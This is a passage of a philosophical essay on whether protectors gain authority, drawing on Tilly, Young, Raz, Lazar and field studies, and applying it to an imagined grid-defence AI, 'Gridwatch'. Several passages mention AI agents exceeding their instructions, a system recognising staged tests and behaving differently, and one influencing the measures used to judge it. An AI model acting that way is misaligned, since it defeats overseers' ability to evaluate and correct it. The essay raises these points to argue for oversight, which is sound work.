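Tilly discusses the economic historian Frederic Lane's distinction between the cost of protection and tribute. In Lane's model, a prince can hold off his enemies and control his subjects for 50 million pounds, but collects 75 million. Lane calls the extra 25 million tribute. If patrols cost Olson's ruler 5 of the 25 coins he collects, the other 20 are tribute. The argument that residents should share the cost of their own safety can justify collecting at most 5 coins.

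A defender of existing states might object that this argument would deny authority to most of them, since most began with somebody like Feng. Hobbes made a similar point about how commonwealths began. But a violent beginning doesn't have to rule out authority forever. Tilly argues that when ordinary people resisted vigorously, rulers had to concede guarantees of rights, courts of appeal and representative assemblies. These let people demand the protection they are due and challenge what rulers demand in return. A state with such institutions can cite them to support its claim to authority, and no longer has to argue that it is better than bandits.

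### The protector as head of the household

Even a protector that didn't cause the danger can use it to get more deference than it deserves. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young (2003), in *The Logic of Masculinist Protection*, compares the security state with a traditional household. In this household, the man protects his wife and children from a dangerous world, and in return they leave the decisions to him. He needn't be a bully and may love them. But the arrangement makes them dependants who owe him obedience, and he looks good partly by comparison with the men outside.

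Writing about the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Young argued that leaders who fight wars abroad and expect loyalty at home put citizens in the position of the wife, even in a democracy. She likened life under such a regime to a protection racket. The American government had not sent the hijackers, so her comparison goes beyond Tilly's test. She objects that citizens give up their standing as equals, entitled to question what the government does, in exchange for safety.

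This explains how the gag could seem reasonable in the river town. If residents see the captain as their brave protector, an editor who questions the levy will seem disloyal, and they may not ask whether her figures are right.

One reply is that much protection doesn't work this way. A bodyguard takes instructions from the person she guards. Firefighters protect a whole city, but no one thinks they should choose its mayor. If ninety households take turns on a night patrol, each guards the others on some nights and is guarded on the rest. Dependence seems to come from residents' lack of control over the protector, and they could gain that control without giving up the protection.

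Young's argument still holds as a warning despite this reply, because frightened people often stop using the control they have. But it doesn't show that protection by itself makes people subordinate, and it gives the protector no reason to expect deference. Small children have to obey their parents partly because they can't yet judge danger for themselves, whereas the residents are adults, and most of them can tell whether the barns are burning.

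### Does protection win obedience?

Researchers have had an unusual chance to study how protection relates to acceptance of armed groups in eastern Congo. In *On the Origins of the State*, Sánchez de la Sierra (2018) reconstructed the history of 239 villages and 411 mining sites from 1995 to 2013. Surveyors spent a week in each village, interviewing households and checking their memories against those of local elders and miners.

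The study uses two jumps in world prices that the armed groups hadn't caused. In 2000, demand for the PlayStation 2 pushed the price of coltan, a mineral used in electronics, from $90 to $590 a kilogram. Coltan is bulky and easy to tax as it leaves the mine. When its American price doubled, an index of taxation, control and protection at coltan mines rose by 0.16 standard deviations. Gold, whose price rose sharply after 2006, is easy to hide, so armed groups moved into the villages where miners spent their earnings. When the gold price doubled, a similar index in those villages rose by 0.33 standard deviations. This fits Olson's theory, since protection appeared where there was something to tax.

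The surveyors also asked households whether they had seen each group that controlled their village as legitimate. The answers varied far more than the protection did:

| Armed group | Seen as legitimate (share of periods in control) | Provided security at mines (share of years) | Members from the village chief's ethnic group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village militias | 75% | 67% | 93% |
| Congolese army units | 69% | 69% | 18–19% |
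| Regional militias | 20% | 62% | 29% |
| Outside armed groups | 17% | 62% | 18–19% |

Providing security can't explain why households accepted the village militias and rejected the outside groups. Ethnic ties may explain why villagers trusted their own militias, but not why they trusted the army. The groups' own violence may explain some of the rest, because the outside groups carried out 60 percent of the 931 recorded attacks on villages and the army only 6 percent. If so, people were applying something like Tilly's test. But the study didn't isolate what made a group acceptable, and some households may have hesitated to criticise an army that was still nearby.

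Acceptance didn't follow material benefit either. Sánchez de la Sierra measured welfare with an index of cattle purchases, weddings and migration into the village. Rule by a militia was associated with a rise of 0.24 standard deviations on this index, rule by army units with a rise of 0.32, and rule by outside groups with no gain. The militias' result came from regional militias, which households had seen as legitimate in only a fifth of cases. Village militias had the most acceptance but showed no clear benefit, though the sample included few of them. Armed groups chose where to settle, so these figures may partly reflect which villages were already doing well.

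*On the Ends of the State*, a later study of the same region by Henn, Mastaki Mugaruka and colleagues, shows how quickly a protector can become the danger. After a military operation stopped rebels from taxing villages, the rebels began plundering the people they had taxed. When the government negotiated with rebels instead, they didn't turn to plunder, but the negotiations damaged the state's legitimacy and encouraged new rebel groups to form. A villager could reasonably want the rebels to go on taxing her because she knew what they might do if they couldn't, but her preference is no evidence that they had a right to the money.

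In Medellín, Colombia, gangs settle disputes and provide security in many neighbourhoods. *Gang rule* (Blattman, Duncan and colleagues 2024; published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025) found that gangs can govern more when the state moves in. Gang leaders told the researchers that they governed to protect their drug profits from the police. Police have less reason to enter an orderly neighbourhood, and residents loyal to the gang give them less help.

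To test this, Blattman and colleagues used the city's 1987 changes to its internal borders, which left some blocks closer to the state's security services than similar blocks nearby. Over three decades, gangs provided more governance on the closer blocks, mainly where potential drug profits were highest. An earlier version of the paper also reports a field experiment in which the city increased its own services in selected neighbourhoods for two years, without reducing gang rule.

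The gangs evidently believe that protection earns loyalty, and they know their neighbourhoods well. But their services help protect a business from the law, and residents may cooperate because they value the help, fear the gang or trust the police even less. The border comparison is good evidence about why gangs govern, but it can't show whether residents think they ought to obey.

The psychologist Tom Tyler asked people that question in a much safer setting. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone in 1984 and 804 of them again a year later. He asked how often they broke everyday laws, such as speeding and littering laws, and whether they felt obliged to obey the law. People who felt obliged to reported breaking it less. Their sense of obligation depended more on whether they thought the police and courts treated people fairly than on how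 well they thought the authorities performed or whether they had got the result they wanted.

Tyler relied on people's reports of their own behaviour, and people who like to think of themselves as law-abiding may also speak well of the courts. Littering in Chicago is also very different from disobeying a militia. Still, among both the Chicago and the Congolese respondents, views of a protector depended on more than whether it kept them safe.

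### Believing that a protector has authority

These studies measure whether people think a protector has legitimate authority, or how people behave, which bears on de facto authority. None measures whether the protector actually has legitimate authority. The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, whom Tilly follows, used "legitimacy" in a third sense, to mean the likelihood that other powerful people will back up a ruler's decisions. By that standard, the captain becomes more legitimate when the neighbouring lords recognise him, regardless of what the residents think or who sent the raiders.

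People's beliefs can still be evidence. A villager who has lived under three armed groups knows a good deal about which of them kept its word, and she can judge them better than a visitor can. But her judgement depends on the information she has. If the captain lies to residents and keeps his payments secret, they may all sincerely believe that the Watch has a right to their obedience. Their belief will make the town easier to govern, even though it is based on his lie.

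Fair treatment can mislead people too. The captain could listen politely to every complaint about the levy, explain his decisions, and apply the rules equally to rich and poor, while still paying the raiders. Tyler's findings suggest that residents would think better of him for treating them fairly. They would be right to value the fair hearings, but he still wouldn't be entitled to the levy.

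## Whether an AI that protects people gains authority over them

Suppose the river town now has a power grid, and its raiders are hackers who cut off the electricity every winter. The town's elected electricity board buys an AI system, Gridwatch, from a private developer and puts it in charge of defending the grid. The blackouts stop. Gridwatch then sends every household four orders:

1. The switch-off: turn off heaters and car chargers tonight, while an attack is under way.
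2. The equipment levy: pay towards new control equipment.
3. The software ban: run no other security software.
4. The gag: publish nothing about Gridwatch's failures.

These match the Watch's curfew, wall levy, guard ban and gag. Unlike the Watch, Gridwatch came because a public body invited it. But Gridwatch has no captain, so it is less clear whom the residents would be obeying.

### Whose orders are they?

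For Hobbes, a bridge's representative gets his authority from the people who own or govern the bridge. Likewise, any authority behind Gridwatch's orders comes from the board, and Gridwatch gains none by being good at its job. But Gridwatch is more like Hobbes's agent than like the bridge, because it sends the messages itself. An agent who exceeds his commission doesn't bind the person who appointed him, so the board might disown any order that turned out badly. A human agent would then have to answer for the order himself. Gridwatch can't resign or pay compensation, so the board, like the owner of a dog that bites, should answer for Gridwatch's orders even when it didn't intend them.

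Steingrüber and Baum (2025) point out in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* that an AI system raises a question of authority only if it issues commands or makes claims on people. A self-driving car that won't exceed a certain speed restricts its passenger without issuing a command. The passenger may have a complaint about coercion, but Steingrüber and Baum hold that the main coercer is whoever set the limit, and the car is only the means. Similarly, if Gridwatch turned off car chargers remotely, the board would need permission to coerce, but residents would have no order to obey. Gridwatch instead tells residents to turn off the chargers themselves, which raises the question of whether they have a duty to obey.

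Steingrüber and Baum add that coercion depends on what else people can do. An AI shopping assistant that refuses to buy meat doesn't coerce anyone who can easily buy it elsewhere, but it might if everyone had to shop through that assistant. The town has only one grid, and the software ban would remove other choices residents still have.

Lazar (2024) argues in *Governing the Algorithmic City* that a person's relation to a bot is so far a relation to the people who design or deploy it, though newer systems may change this. That leaves the developer and the board. Suppose the developer sends out an update that changes which districts lose power first. The board is still making the decision if it can inspect and refuse the update. Otherwise, the developer is governing part of the town in the board's name, which nobody gave it the right to do. Adams's requirement that a commander accept responsibility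 for giving orders also favours the board, whose members must explain their decisions to voters.

### Promises, thanks and shared power

Nobody in the town has promised Gridwatch anything. Hobbes, on one reading, would presume that residents consent to whatever keeps them safe. Gridwatch could make this presumption look scientific by analysing residents' messages and predicting that 80 percent of residents would approve the levy.

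*AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) gives a good reason not to treat that figure as consent. Revel and Pénigaud examine AI tools that predict or summarise what a group wants. They argue that a group has no single will independent of the procedures used to find it, and that each procedure depends on its designers' choices. In their view, such summaries can help people discover where they agree but shouldn't bind them. If the board wants to know whether residents accept the levy, it should ask them.

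Gridwatch also has to classify some activity as hostile. A student who probes the grid's website for weaknesses to report may look exactly like a hacker. In Schmitt's theory the protector decides who the enemy is, so she could not appeal. An elected board could read her report and correct the mistake.

Gratitude gives Gridwatch very little claim to obedience, since there is no good evidence that it makes the special effort or sacrifice that Simmons requires. The engineers who worked through Christmas to install it may deserve thanks, but the residents can thank them without obeying them or Gridwatch.

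Fairness and rescue support the switch-off much better. Suppose the grid can carry 600 kilowatts during an attack, and the hospital needs 200. Each of the town's hundred households uses 10 kilowatts with its heater and charger on and 2 with them off. If everyone leaves them on, the town needs 1,200 kilowatts and the grid fails. If everyone turns them off, the town needs 400. The grid can therefore cope if 25 households ignore the order, but a 26th would overload it.

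A resident who leaves her charger on is relying on at least 75 other households to turn theirs off. Those households can complain that she is free riding, and the hospital's patients have a more serious complaint if the power fails. She would owe them the same duty if a human engineer had sent the message. Gridwatch's order matters because it lets everyone coordinate what to turn off and when.

### A record that residents can't check

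Raz's service conception looks the most favourable to Gridwatch. An attack on a grid can succeed before an engineer has finished reading the first alert, so residents may do much better by following instructions than by judging the danger for themselves. In the preprint *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) considers Raz's theory the most promising route to legitimate authority for an AI system. People would only have to assess the system's record, as they do with a central bank, without needing to understand its reasoning.

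Rost thinks that even judging a system's record becomes difficult when the system is far more capable than the people it governs. They have to compare what happened with what would have happened without it, but the system may have changed so many things that nobody can make a fair comparison. It could also anticipate which measurements people would use and influence the results. Someone would then have to decide whether the measurements were reliable, and perhaps only the system could.

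This argument concerns superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds people in almost every field. Gridwatch does only one job, and anyone can see whether the lights are on. But residents still can't tell whether they needed to obey on a particular night. If they all turn off their heaters and the power stays on, Gridwatch may have stopped a serious attack or raised a false alarm. A resident of the old town could look out of her attic for raiders, but Gridwatch's residents can check for hackers only in its own log.

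The board could learn more by staging attacks. Suppose independent testers attack the grid on 20 nights and leave it alone on another 20. Gridwatch orders a switch-off on 18 of the attack nights and 3 of the quiet ones. It has caught 90 percent of the attacks, which sounds excellent, and raised false alarms on 15 percent of the quiet nights. Now suppose that real attacks come on only 20 nights in 1,000:

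| | Attack | No attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nights | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| Switch-off ordered | 18 | 147 | 165 |

Only 18 of the 165 orders, or about 11 percent, come on a night when there is an attack. Residents may still have good reason to obey, because keeping a hospital running matters more than a cold evening. But they need to know the number of false alarms to judge this, and a protector that reports only the attacks it has stopped omits that number. The board also learns much less from the test if Gridwatch can recognise a staged attack and responds to it differently.

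Rost distinguishes reasoning that people can't see from reasoning that they couldn't follow even with full access to it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, although its developer kept the method secret. The court required warnings about the program's limits and didn't let it determine the sentence. A town could do a lot about hidden reasoning by contract, for instance by requiring Gridwatch's developer to open its logs to outside engineers. Rost thinks only reasoning that nobody could follow would require a new theory of political legitimacy.

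Rost also argues that several safeguards may fail together. A central bank that explains itself badly still has to answer to legislators, who have their own economists and can replace the bank's leaders. These safeguards are separate, but they all depend on someone outside the bank being able to judge its work. If nobody on the electricity board could assess Gridwatch without asking Gridwatch, the board couldn't evaluate its explanations, question it properly or know when to replace it. This is probably Rost's most useful point, because it doesn't depend on superintelligence. A board that dismissed its own engineers would have the same problem with a fairly ordinary system.

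Critics can object that Rost's tests come from democratic theory, so a non-human ruler was bound to fail them. Rost replies that existing institutions do well on some tests and badly on others. This shows that people can use the tests to tell good arrangements from bad ones, but the reply won't persuade someone who thinks only results matter.

### Stopping attacks and staying within limits

A system can reliably stop hackers and still do things nobody authorised. In 2026, AI developers' own agents acted outside the scope the developers had given them. The board therefore has to ask how often Gridwatch exceeds its instructions, as well as how many attacks it stops.

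A clean record is weaker evidence against rare failures than it seems. Suppose Gridwatch has gone 300 nights without exceeding its instructions. If it had a 1 in 100 chance of exceeding them each night, it would get through 300 nights only about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the board can be fairly confident that the risk is lower than that. But if the chance were 1 in 1,000, it would get through 300 nights about 74 percent of the time, so the record is little evidence against a risk of that size. At that rate, Gridwatch would exceed its instructions three or four times in ten years on average.

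Three or four failures might be tolerable if Gridwatch can only send messages, but not if it controls the hospital's electricity. The calculation also treats every night alike, but Gridwatch may be more likely to do something unexpected when hackers try something new, which is when residents most need it to work.

The closest current example is cyber defence, where engineers use the most capable AI models to find weaknesses in software and write repairs. These models can also help attackers, and a faulty repair can create a new weakness that an engineer overlooks, so engineers have good reason both to use the models and to check their work. A model that only suggests repairs gives no orders to the people the software protects, so on Steingrüber and Baum's account the question of its authority doesn't arise. The town could get some of Gridwatch's protection by having it propose changes to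 the grid for the board's engineers to make. The engineers would be too slow to stop some attacks, and for those the board might let Gridwatch act without waiting for them, within limits the board had set beforehand.

### Who authorised it?

Even if Gridwatch never made a mistake, Lazar would want to know how it used its power and who had given it the right to do so. He would limit power to what its purpose requires, and he would want people to be able to learn the rules in advance, see the evidence behind a decision that harms them, and challenge the decision. He also thinks the right to govern comes from democratic authorisation, which has to be public.

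Lazar imagines a town that appoints 100 special constables to stop people from dropping litter. A computer chooses them at random, tells only them, and keeps no record. The next day, one of them tells you to pick up some litter that you didn't drop. He can't show that he is a constable, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give him any authority.

Gridwatch has the same problem if its orders arrive as text messages. Hackers could send a false message telling every household to turn on its heater at six o'clock. A resident who can't tell real orders from false ones can hardly have a duty to obey them. The board would have to announce what Gridwatch may order and give people a way to check orders, such as a telephone number.

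Lazar thinks the powerful can often meet his requirement by explaining their decision-making system well enough for a reasonably competent citizen to tell whether they are governing legitimately, so Gridwatch doesn't have to explain every decision before anyone acts on it. The board could publish the order in which districts lose power, and a household that spent the night without heating could see the evidence the following week.

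AI researchers call a system aligned when it pursues suitable goals and behaves safely. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that calling a system legitimate because it is aligned "mistakes performance for authorization". Social media companies, for example, let far more people publish their opinions, but the public still questioned why a few companies should decide what everyone could say. Meta set up a court-like body to review its decisions about users' posts. Abiri thinks such a body can make a company's use of power fairer but does not justify the company having that power.

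Abiri defines legitimacy as a widespread belief that power is rightful, which is close to what Tyler measured in Chicago. But the distinction between alignment and authorisation doesn't depend on this definition. The developer can make Gridwatch safer by improving its software, but that doesn't give Gridwatch a right to rule the town.

Gridwatch has a better answer to Lazar's second question than the Watch had, because an elected board installed it. The board can authorize it to defend the grid, and perhaps to collect a levy that the board has approved. But the board can't give Gridwatch a power that the board itself lacks, such as the power to censor the newspaper.

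### Kind masters

The residents might authorise Gridwatch one year and be unable to withdraw their permission the next. The philosopher Philip Pettit would call this domination. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, quotes Pettit's definition, on which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices that the other could make. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the more powerful party to take account of people's interests as they see them. A slave whose master is kind and never interferes is still dominated, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. Citizens of a democracy aren't dominated by its laws if they can effectively contest them.

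Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, applies this to superintelligence. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that if people were lucky, computers might keep them as pets. Sparrow replies that people would still be pets even if their owners were kind. A superintelligence would have to do more than ask people what they wanted before it acted. They would also have to be able to stop it when its reasons didn't convince them, and people who worry about superintelligence usually assume that nobody could.

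One reply is that an AI system unable to act against people wouldn't dominate them. Such a system would leave them free, but Sparrow doubts that designers could impose this limit on a superintelligence. Sparrow distinguishes it from a system that would never want to harm people. They are still at that system's mercy if it could harm them if its wishes changed. Making its motives permanent could also lock in a mistake about what people's interests are.

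The reply works better for Gridwatch, because engineers can limit what it can do without knowing its motives. They could keep the hospital's supply outside its control and install switches that restore power after 30 minutes unless an engineer extends the cut. Gridwatch then couldn't black out the town for a week, whatever went wrong in its software. But someone can still remove those limits. If only the developer's staff can, residents are exposed to the developer's power, and the board needs some control over those staff.

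Lazar rejects Pettit's standard because nobody can remove every possibility of interference, and he would rather reduce the risk of wrongful interference. He has a point, since the town's electricians could also cut off everyone's power if they all conspired. But they would have to persuade one another, courts could punish them, and other electricians could repair the damage. Gridwatch's power is more worrying if there are no comparable checks on it.

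Domination doesn't cancel every duty. A resident should turn off her heater if the hospital needs the electricity, even if nobody can control Gridwatch. She can still object to depending on it and try to change the arrangement.

### The case for handing over decisions

Some writers would hand over much more to AI than the defence of a power grid. Matthew Adelstein, a former visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought, argues for this in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), published under the pen name Bentham's Bulldog. He argues that AI systems could become more virtuous and intelligent than people, and could make decisions faster when technology was changing quickly. He also thinks that nearly every society has made terrible moral mistakes and that ours is probably making some now. In his view, AI systems that reflected on moral questions and changed their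 minds could correct mistakes that people would refuse to correct.

He sets demanding conditions. Before people hand over most important decisions, the systems should have:

- strong evidence that they aren't secretly pursuing aims of their own
- real skill in moral philosophy
- a willingness to revise their values
- stable preferences that change only for good reasons
- enough intelligence for the decisions they will make
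- a good record in less important decisions, such as running a company.

Bentham's Bulldog says current systems are not stable enough. If the handover happens early, he wants a legal process that lets people take power back. His argument therefore gives today's residents no reason to obey Gridwatch on everything, though it suggests they might one day have reason to follow an AI system on many more matters.

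He answers the objection that people would lose their say by saying that they already hand decisions to elected representatives. He adds that nobody thinks people who know nothing about cancer should vote on which treatments to develop. But voters can remove their representatives, and scientists who develop a drug without a vote can't make anyone take it. Estlund's objection that knowing best doesn't make someone the boss applies to the cancer comparison.

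He also argues against giving people a veto, comparing them to an amateur who could veto the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves and would only make him play worse. In chess, most of the amateur's vetoes would be mistakes, but the amateur and Carlsen both know what counts as winning. Residents may disagree about how many cold evenings a more secure grid is worth, and Gridwatch's skill at catching hackers doesn't settle that disagreement.

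Bentham's Bulldog would answer that a morally reflective system could judge this better too. If so, the residents ought to take its advice very seriously, and they might vote to follow it. Its authority would then depend on their vote as well as its judgement. Someone who thinks that only good decisions matter will consider the vote a formality, and Bentham's Bulldog and Lazar disagree mainly about this.

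He has another argument that doesn't depend on AI systems being wiser. If conscious digital minds come to outnumber people, he says, excluding them from political decisions would disenfranchise most of the population. If they had interests like ours, this would be a serious reason to give them a vote. But their claim to vote would come from being members of the community, whether or not they had protected anyone, and it wouldn't oblige other members to obey them.

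The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo distinguished handing over trust from handing over decisions in a March 2026 essay cited in *three thoughts on civilisational handoff*. People hand over trust when AI systems could do them serious harm if they chose to. They hand over decisions when AI systems in effect decide, even if a person still has to approve. The electricity board hands over trust by connecting Gridwatch to the hospital's supply, even if engineers make every decision about how to use it. It hands over decisions if an engineer approves every proposal within two seconds because Gridwatch's judgement has always turned out to be better.

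The line between handing over trust and handing over decisions is hard to draw in practice. A company's staff could ruin it if they all tried, but few people would say its owners have handed over trust in Kokotajlo's sense. Still, the distinction helps show that neither kind of handover creates authority. Drivers trust a manufacturer's brakes with their lives but don't have to obey the manufacturer. An investor who lets a program choose her shares has handed over those decisions, but she doesn't wrong the program by closing her account.

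### Which orders survive

The order to switch off is the easiest to defend. Most residents should turn off their heaters and chargers if the board has authorised Gridwatch to give the order, they can check that the message is real, and false alarms don't do too much harm. They owe this to the hospital's patients and to the other households. A household that needs its heater to keep a sick baby warm should have an exemption, which the board has to arrange beforehand because nobody can hear an appeal during an attack.

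The equipment levy can also bind residents, but only if the board sets it. Gridwatch may be able to identify which equipment would work best, but the residents and the people they elect should decide how much to spend on it and how to share the cost. The developer shouldn't decide these things either, especially if it makes the equipment.

Part of the software ban may be justified. Two programs that control the same switches could interfere with each other, so the board could reasonably allow only one. But that is no reason to forbid security software on a resident's laptop. A broad ban would also benefit the developer by removing its competitors, and it could stop outside engineers from using their own software to check whether Gridwatch's alarms are real.

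The order forbidding people to publish anything about Gridwatch's failures is not justified. The board could ask someone who finds a weakness in the grid to keep the details private until engineers have repaired it, since hackers could use them. But the order also forbids people to publish how many of Gridwatch's 165 switch-offs came on nights without an attack.

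## How a protector's claim to deference grows and how it can be stopped

A protector's claim to obedience can grow for good reasons. If the river town faces more raiders, or the Watch gets better at predicting them, residents may have reason to follow more of its orders. But the claim can also grow while the danger and the quality of the protection stay the same. Residents may not notice, because each order requires only a little more than the one before.

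In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) suggests measuring power by its degree, scope and concentration. Degree is how much the powerful can do to someone, scope is how much of that person's life they can affect, and concentration depends on how many people the same party has power over. The Watch increases the degree of its power if it starts banishing curfew-breakers instead of fining them. It increases the scope if it also decides who may travel, and the concentration if it takes over the next town.

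### Residents get out of practice

Suppose a resident makes ten kinds of decision about danger, such as when to travel and where to keep her cattle. She is right 50 percent of the time on one kind, 55 percent on the next, and so on up to 95. The Watch is right 82 percent of the time on all ten. By Raz's normal justification thesis, she has reason to defer on the seven kinds where she scores 80 or less. After she has left decisions to the Watch for some years, lack of practice has lowered all her scores by ten points. She now has reason to defer on nine kinds, although the Watch is still right only 82 percent of the time.

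| | Before | After disuse |
|---|---|---|
| Her scores | 50 to 95 | 40 to 85 |
| Kinds of decision on which she should defer | 7 | 9 |
| Her average if she decides everything herself | 72.5 | 62.5 |
| Her average if she defers where the Watch is better | 84.4 | 82.3 |
| What she gains from the Watch's judgement | 11.9 | 19.8 |

In the bottom row, the captain is worse off than before, because she is right less often even with the Watch's help. Her gain from the Watch has grown only because she would now do so badly alone. She could still use that larger gain to argue that the Watch is worth far more to her than it used to be.

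The example assumes that when she stops making some kinds of decision, she gets worse at every kind, including those she still makes. If she got worse only at the seven kinds she had handed over, she would have reason to defer only on those, and the Watch's claim would not spread to new decisions. Even then, she would find it harder to take the seven back or to notice when the Watch got them wrong.

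The best-known evidence of such a loss comes from doctors. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks through a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting them. According to Zhou's summary in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), 19 experienced doctors found an adenoma or cancer in 28.4 percent of their examinations in the three months before the system arrived. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 percent of the examinations they still did without AI.

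Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford, gives several reasons for caution. The patients before and after differed somewhat, and Budzyń and colleagues didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which can make a large difference. The doctors also found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who stopped using an AI system. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of the system. Inexperienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9 percent of examinations before, 39.5 percent with AI and 36.3 percent afterwards. The rate for experienced doctors stayed between 26 and 29 percent throughout. Neither group's final rate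 differed significantly from its initial rate, though some of the inexperienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase.

Both studies could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when they worked without it, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear after the AI is gone. That would reassure a hospital that plans to switch its system off, but not a town whose protector never leaves. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of the medical evidence, Sánchez (2026) treats the Polish result as a signal that needs further testing and concludes that nobody has established how large or lasting such losses are.

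Outside medicine, researchers have mostly tested people soon after taking AI help away. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised experiments on mathematics and reading with 1,222 people, in which those who had used AI did worse on their own afterwards and gave up sooner. How people use the help also seems to matter. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), later skill depended less on how often people asked for help than on how much reasoning they still did themselves. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a school experiment in which a tutoring program that guided pupils largely avoided the harm that unrestricted AI caused, but notes that none of these results establishes lasting skill loss.

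People may also defer when they still know enough to decide for themselves. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, used artificial smoke and a fire alarm to test whether people would follow a robot out of a building. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, a hidden researcher controlled the robot, which had first led some volunteers into the wrong room, while experimenters had told others that it had broken down. Robinette said that all the volunteers still followed it towards an exit at the back, although they had come in through a marked door. People did question the robot when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency, but some still followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

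Following the robot to the back exit wasn't foolish, because smoke filled the hallway that led to the marked door. Later work by one of the same researchers makes the result look less general. In earlier computer simulations that Nayyar and Wagner describe in *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023), people often followed the crowd even when the robot pointed another way. People in a simulation aren't frightened in the same way, and the 2016 volunteers had no running crowd to follow, so it is hard to say which result better predicts behavior in a real fire.

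Residents can avoid losing their skill by practising. Suppose the resident decides one case in ten for herself even on the seven kinds where the Watch is better. She is right 65 percent of the time on those, 17 points less often than the Watch, so her average over all ten kinds falls from 84.4 to 83.2 percent. If she lost her skill, it would fall to 82.3, so the practice is worthwhile if one case in ten is enough to stay sharp. Nobody knows whether it is, and a wrong decision on a practice night could get her killed. The town could reduce that risk by holding drills when no raiders are near.

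Practice tends to lapse when nothing goes wrong. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) contrasts the rules for nuclear reactors, which require both practice and periodic tests, with an aviation regulator that encouraged practice but didn't measure it. The reactor model is better for the town, as long as the tests cover the right skill. A resident who only reviews the Watch's plans isn't practising making them, so the test should have her plan a night's defence from scratch.

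### Nobody sees the raids that didn't happen

The town had ten raids a year before the Watch came, and now it has none. The captain says the Watch prevents ten raids a year, and the residents have no obvious way to disprove it.

An outsider could compare the river town with similar towns nearby that have no Watch. Suppose raids on those towns fell from ten a year to four over the same period because the raiders had better harvests at home. Without the Watch, the river town would probably also have had about four raids a year, so the Watch prevents about four, not ten. A levy that was worth paying to stop ten raids may not be worth paying to stop four.

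This comparison can mislead too. If the Watch drove raiders towards the other towns, as mafia protection in Sicily could push thieves towards unprotected farms, the comparison makes the Watch look more useful than it is. It understates the Watch's usefulness if the patrols frightened raiders out of the whole valley. An evaluator would have to find out where the raiders went.

The colonoscopy research raises a similar difficulty. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 percent of examinations with AI and 36.7 percent without it. Budzyń and colleagues asked whether some of that gap might exist because doctors' unassisted work had got worse after they started using AI. Zhou thinks nobody can tell without looking at how the doctors in each trial were chosen. If some of the gap does come from that decline, the AI gets credit for making up for a weakness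 it caused, as the Watch did in the bottom row of the table.

Independent evaluation can lead people to give up a protector they don't need. When Zhou's hospital tried a detection system for three months, doctors found adenomas in 40.1 percent of examinations with it and 41.8 percent without. The difference was too small to mean much, and the unit didn't keep the system.

Hospitals can do this fairly easily because they can examine some patients without AI. A town can't leave half its streets unguarded to measure how much damage the Watch prevents. It can compare itself with other towns, or stage attacks as the electricity board did with Gridwatch, but it has to pay for this and accept a rough answer. It also needs a few evaluators who don't rely on the Watch's own records and experts, or this safeguard will fail along with the others, as Rost warned.

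A good protector can also suffer because people don't see the dangers it averts. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that institutions spend on visible crises and neglect prevention. A town that has had no raids for ten years might well cut the patrols that kept the raiders away. An honest captain of those patrols therefore has a reason to want an independent evaluation, and residents should be suspicious of a captain who resists one.

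### The protector decides what counts as danger

Schmitt held that the protector has the right to decide who the enemy is. In practice, protectors have often gained this power gradually, through agreements that seemed to limit them.

In 1881 French troops entered Tunisia after tribesmen from its border region raided French Algeria. The bey, Tunisia's ruler, signed the Treaty of Bardo, under which France promised to protect him and occupied parts of his country. The occupation was to end when the French and Tunisian military authorities agreed that the local administration could keep order. Two years later, the bey signed another agreement to carry out whatever administrative, legal and financial reforms France thought useful. The original danger was raiding on the border, but France now claimed a say in the courts and the budget, and it stayed until 1956.

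The Treaty of Bardo set a condition for ending the occupation but no date. Since French officers had to agree that the condition was met, France could stay for as long as it saw a danger. Similarly, a promise by the Watch to leave "when the town is safe" commits it to very little if the Watch helps decide when that is.

The historians Lauren Benton and Adam Clulow, who edited *Protection and Empire* (2017) with Bain Attwood, show how widely empires used the language of protection over five centuries. It appeared in treaties, tribute and trade, and weak and strong rulers alike used it. Sometimes an empire itself paid for safe passage. So an appeal to protection doesn't by itself show that one side was deceiving the other. But because the word could describe both an alliance between near equals and something close to annexation, a protector could move from the first towards the second while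 still calling the relationship protection.

The problem also arises with the United Nations. In 2005 governments agreed that every state has a responsibility to protect its population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. If a state manifestly fails, other states may act through the UN Security Council. The legal scholar Anne Orford, in *International Authority and the Responsibility to Protect* (2011), argues that this doctrine matters less for creating new duties than for justifying powers that UN officials had been building up since the 1950s through peacekeeping and the administration of territories. She connects the doctrine with Hobbes and Schmitt, and asks who decides what protection requires.

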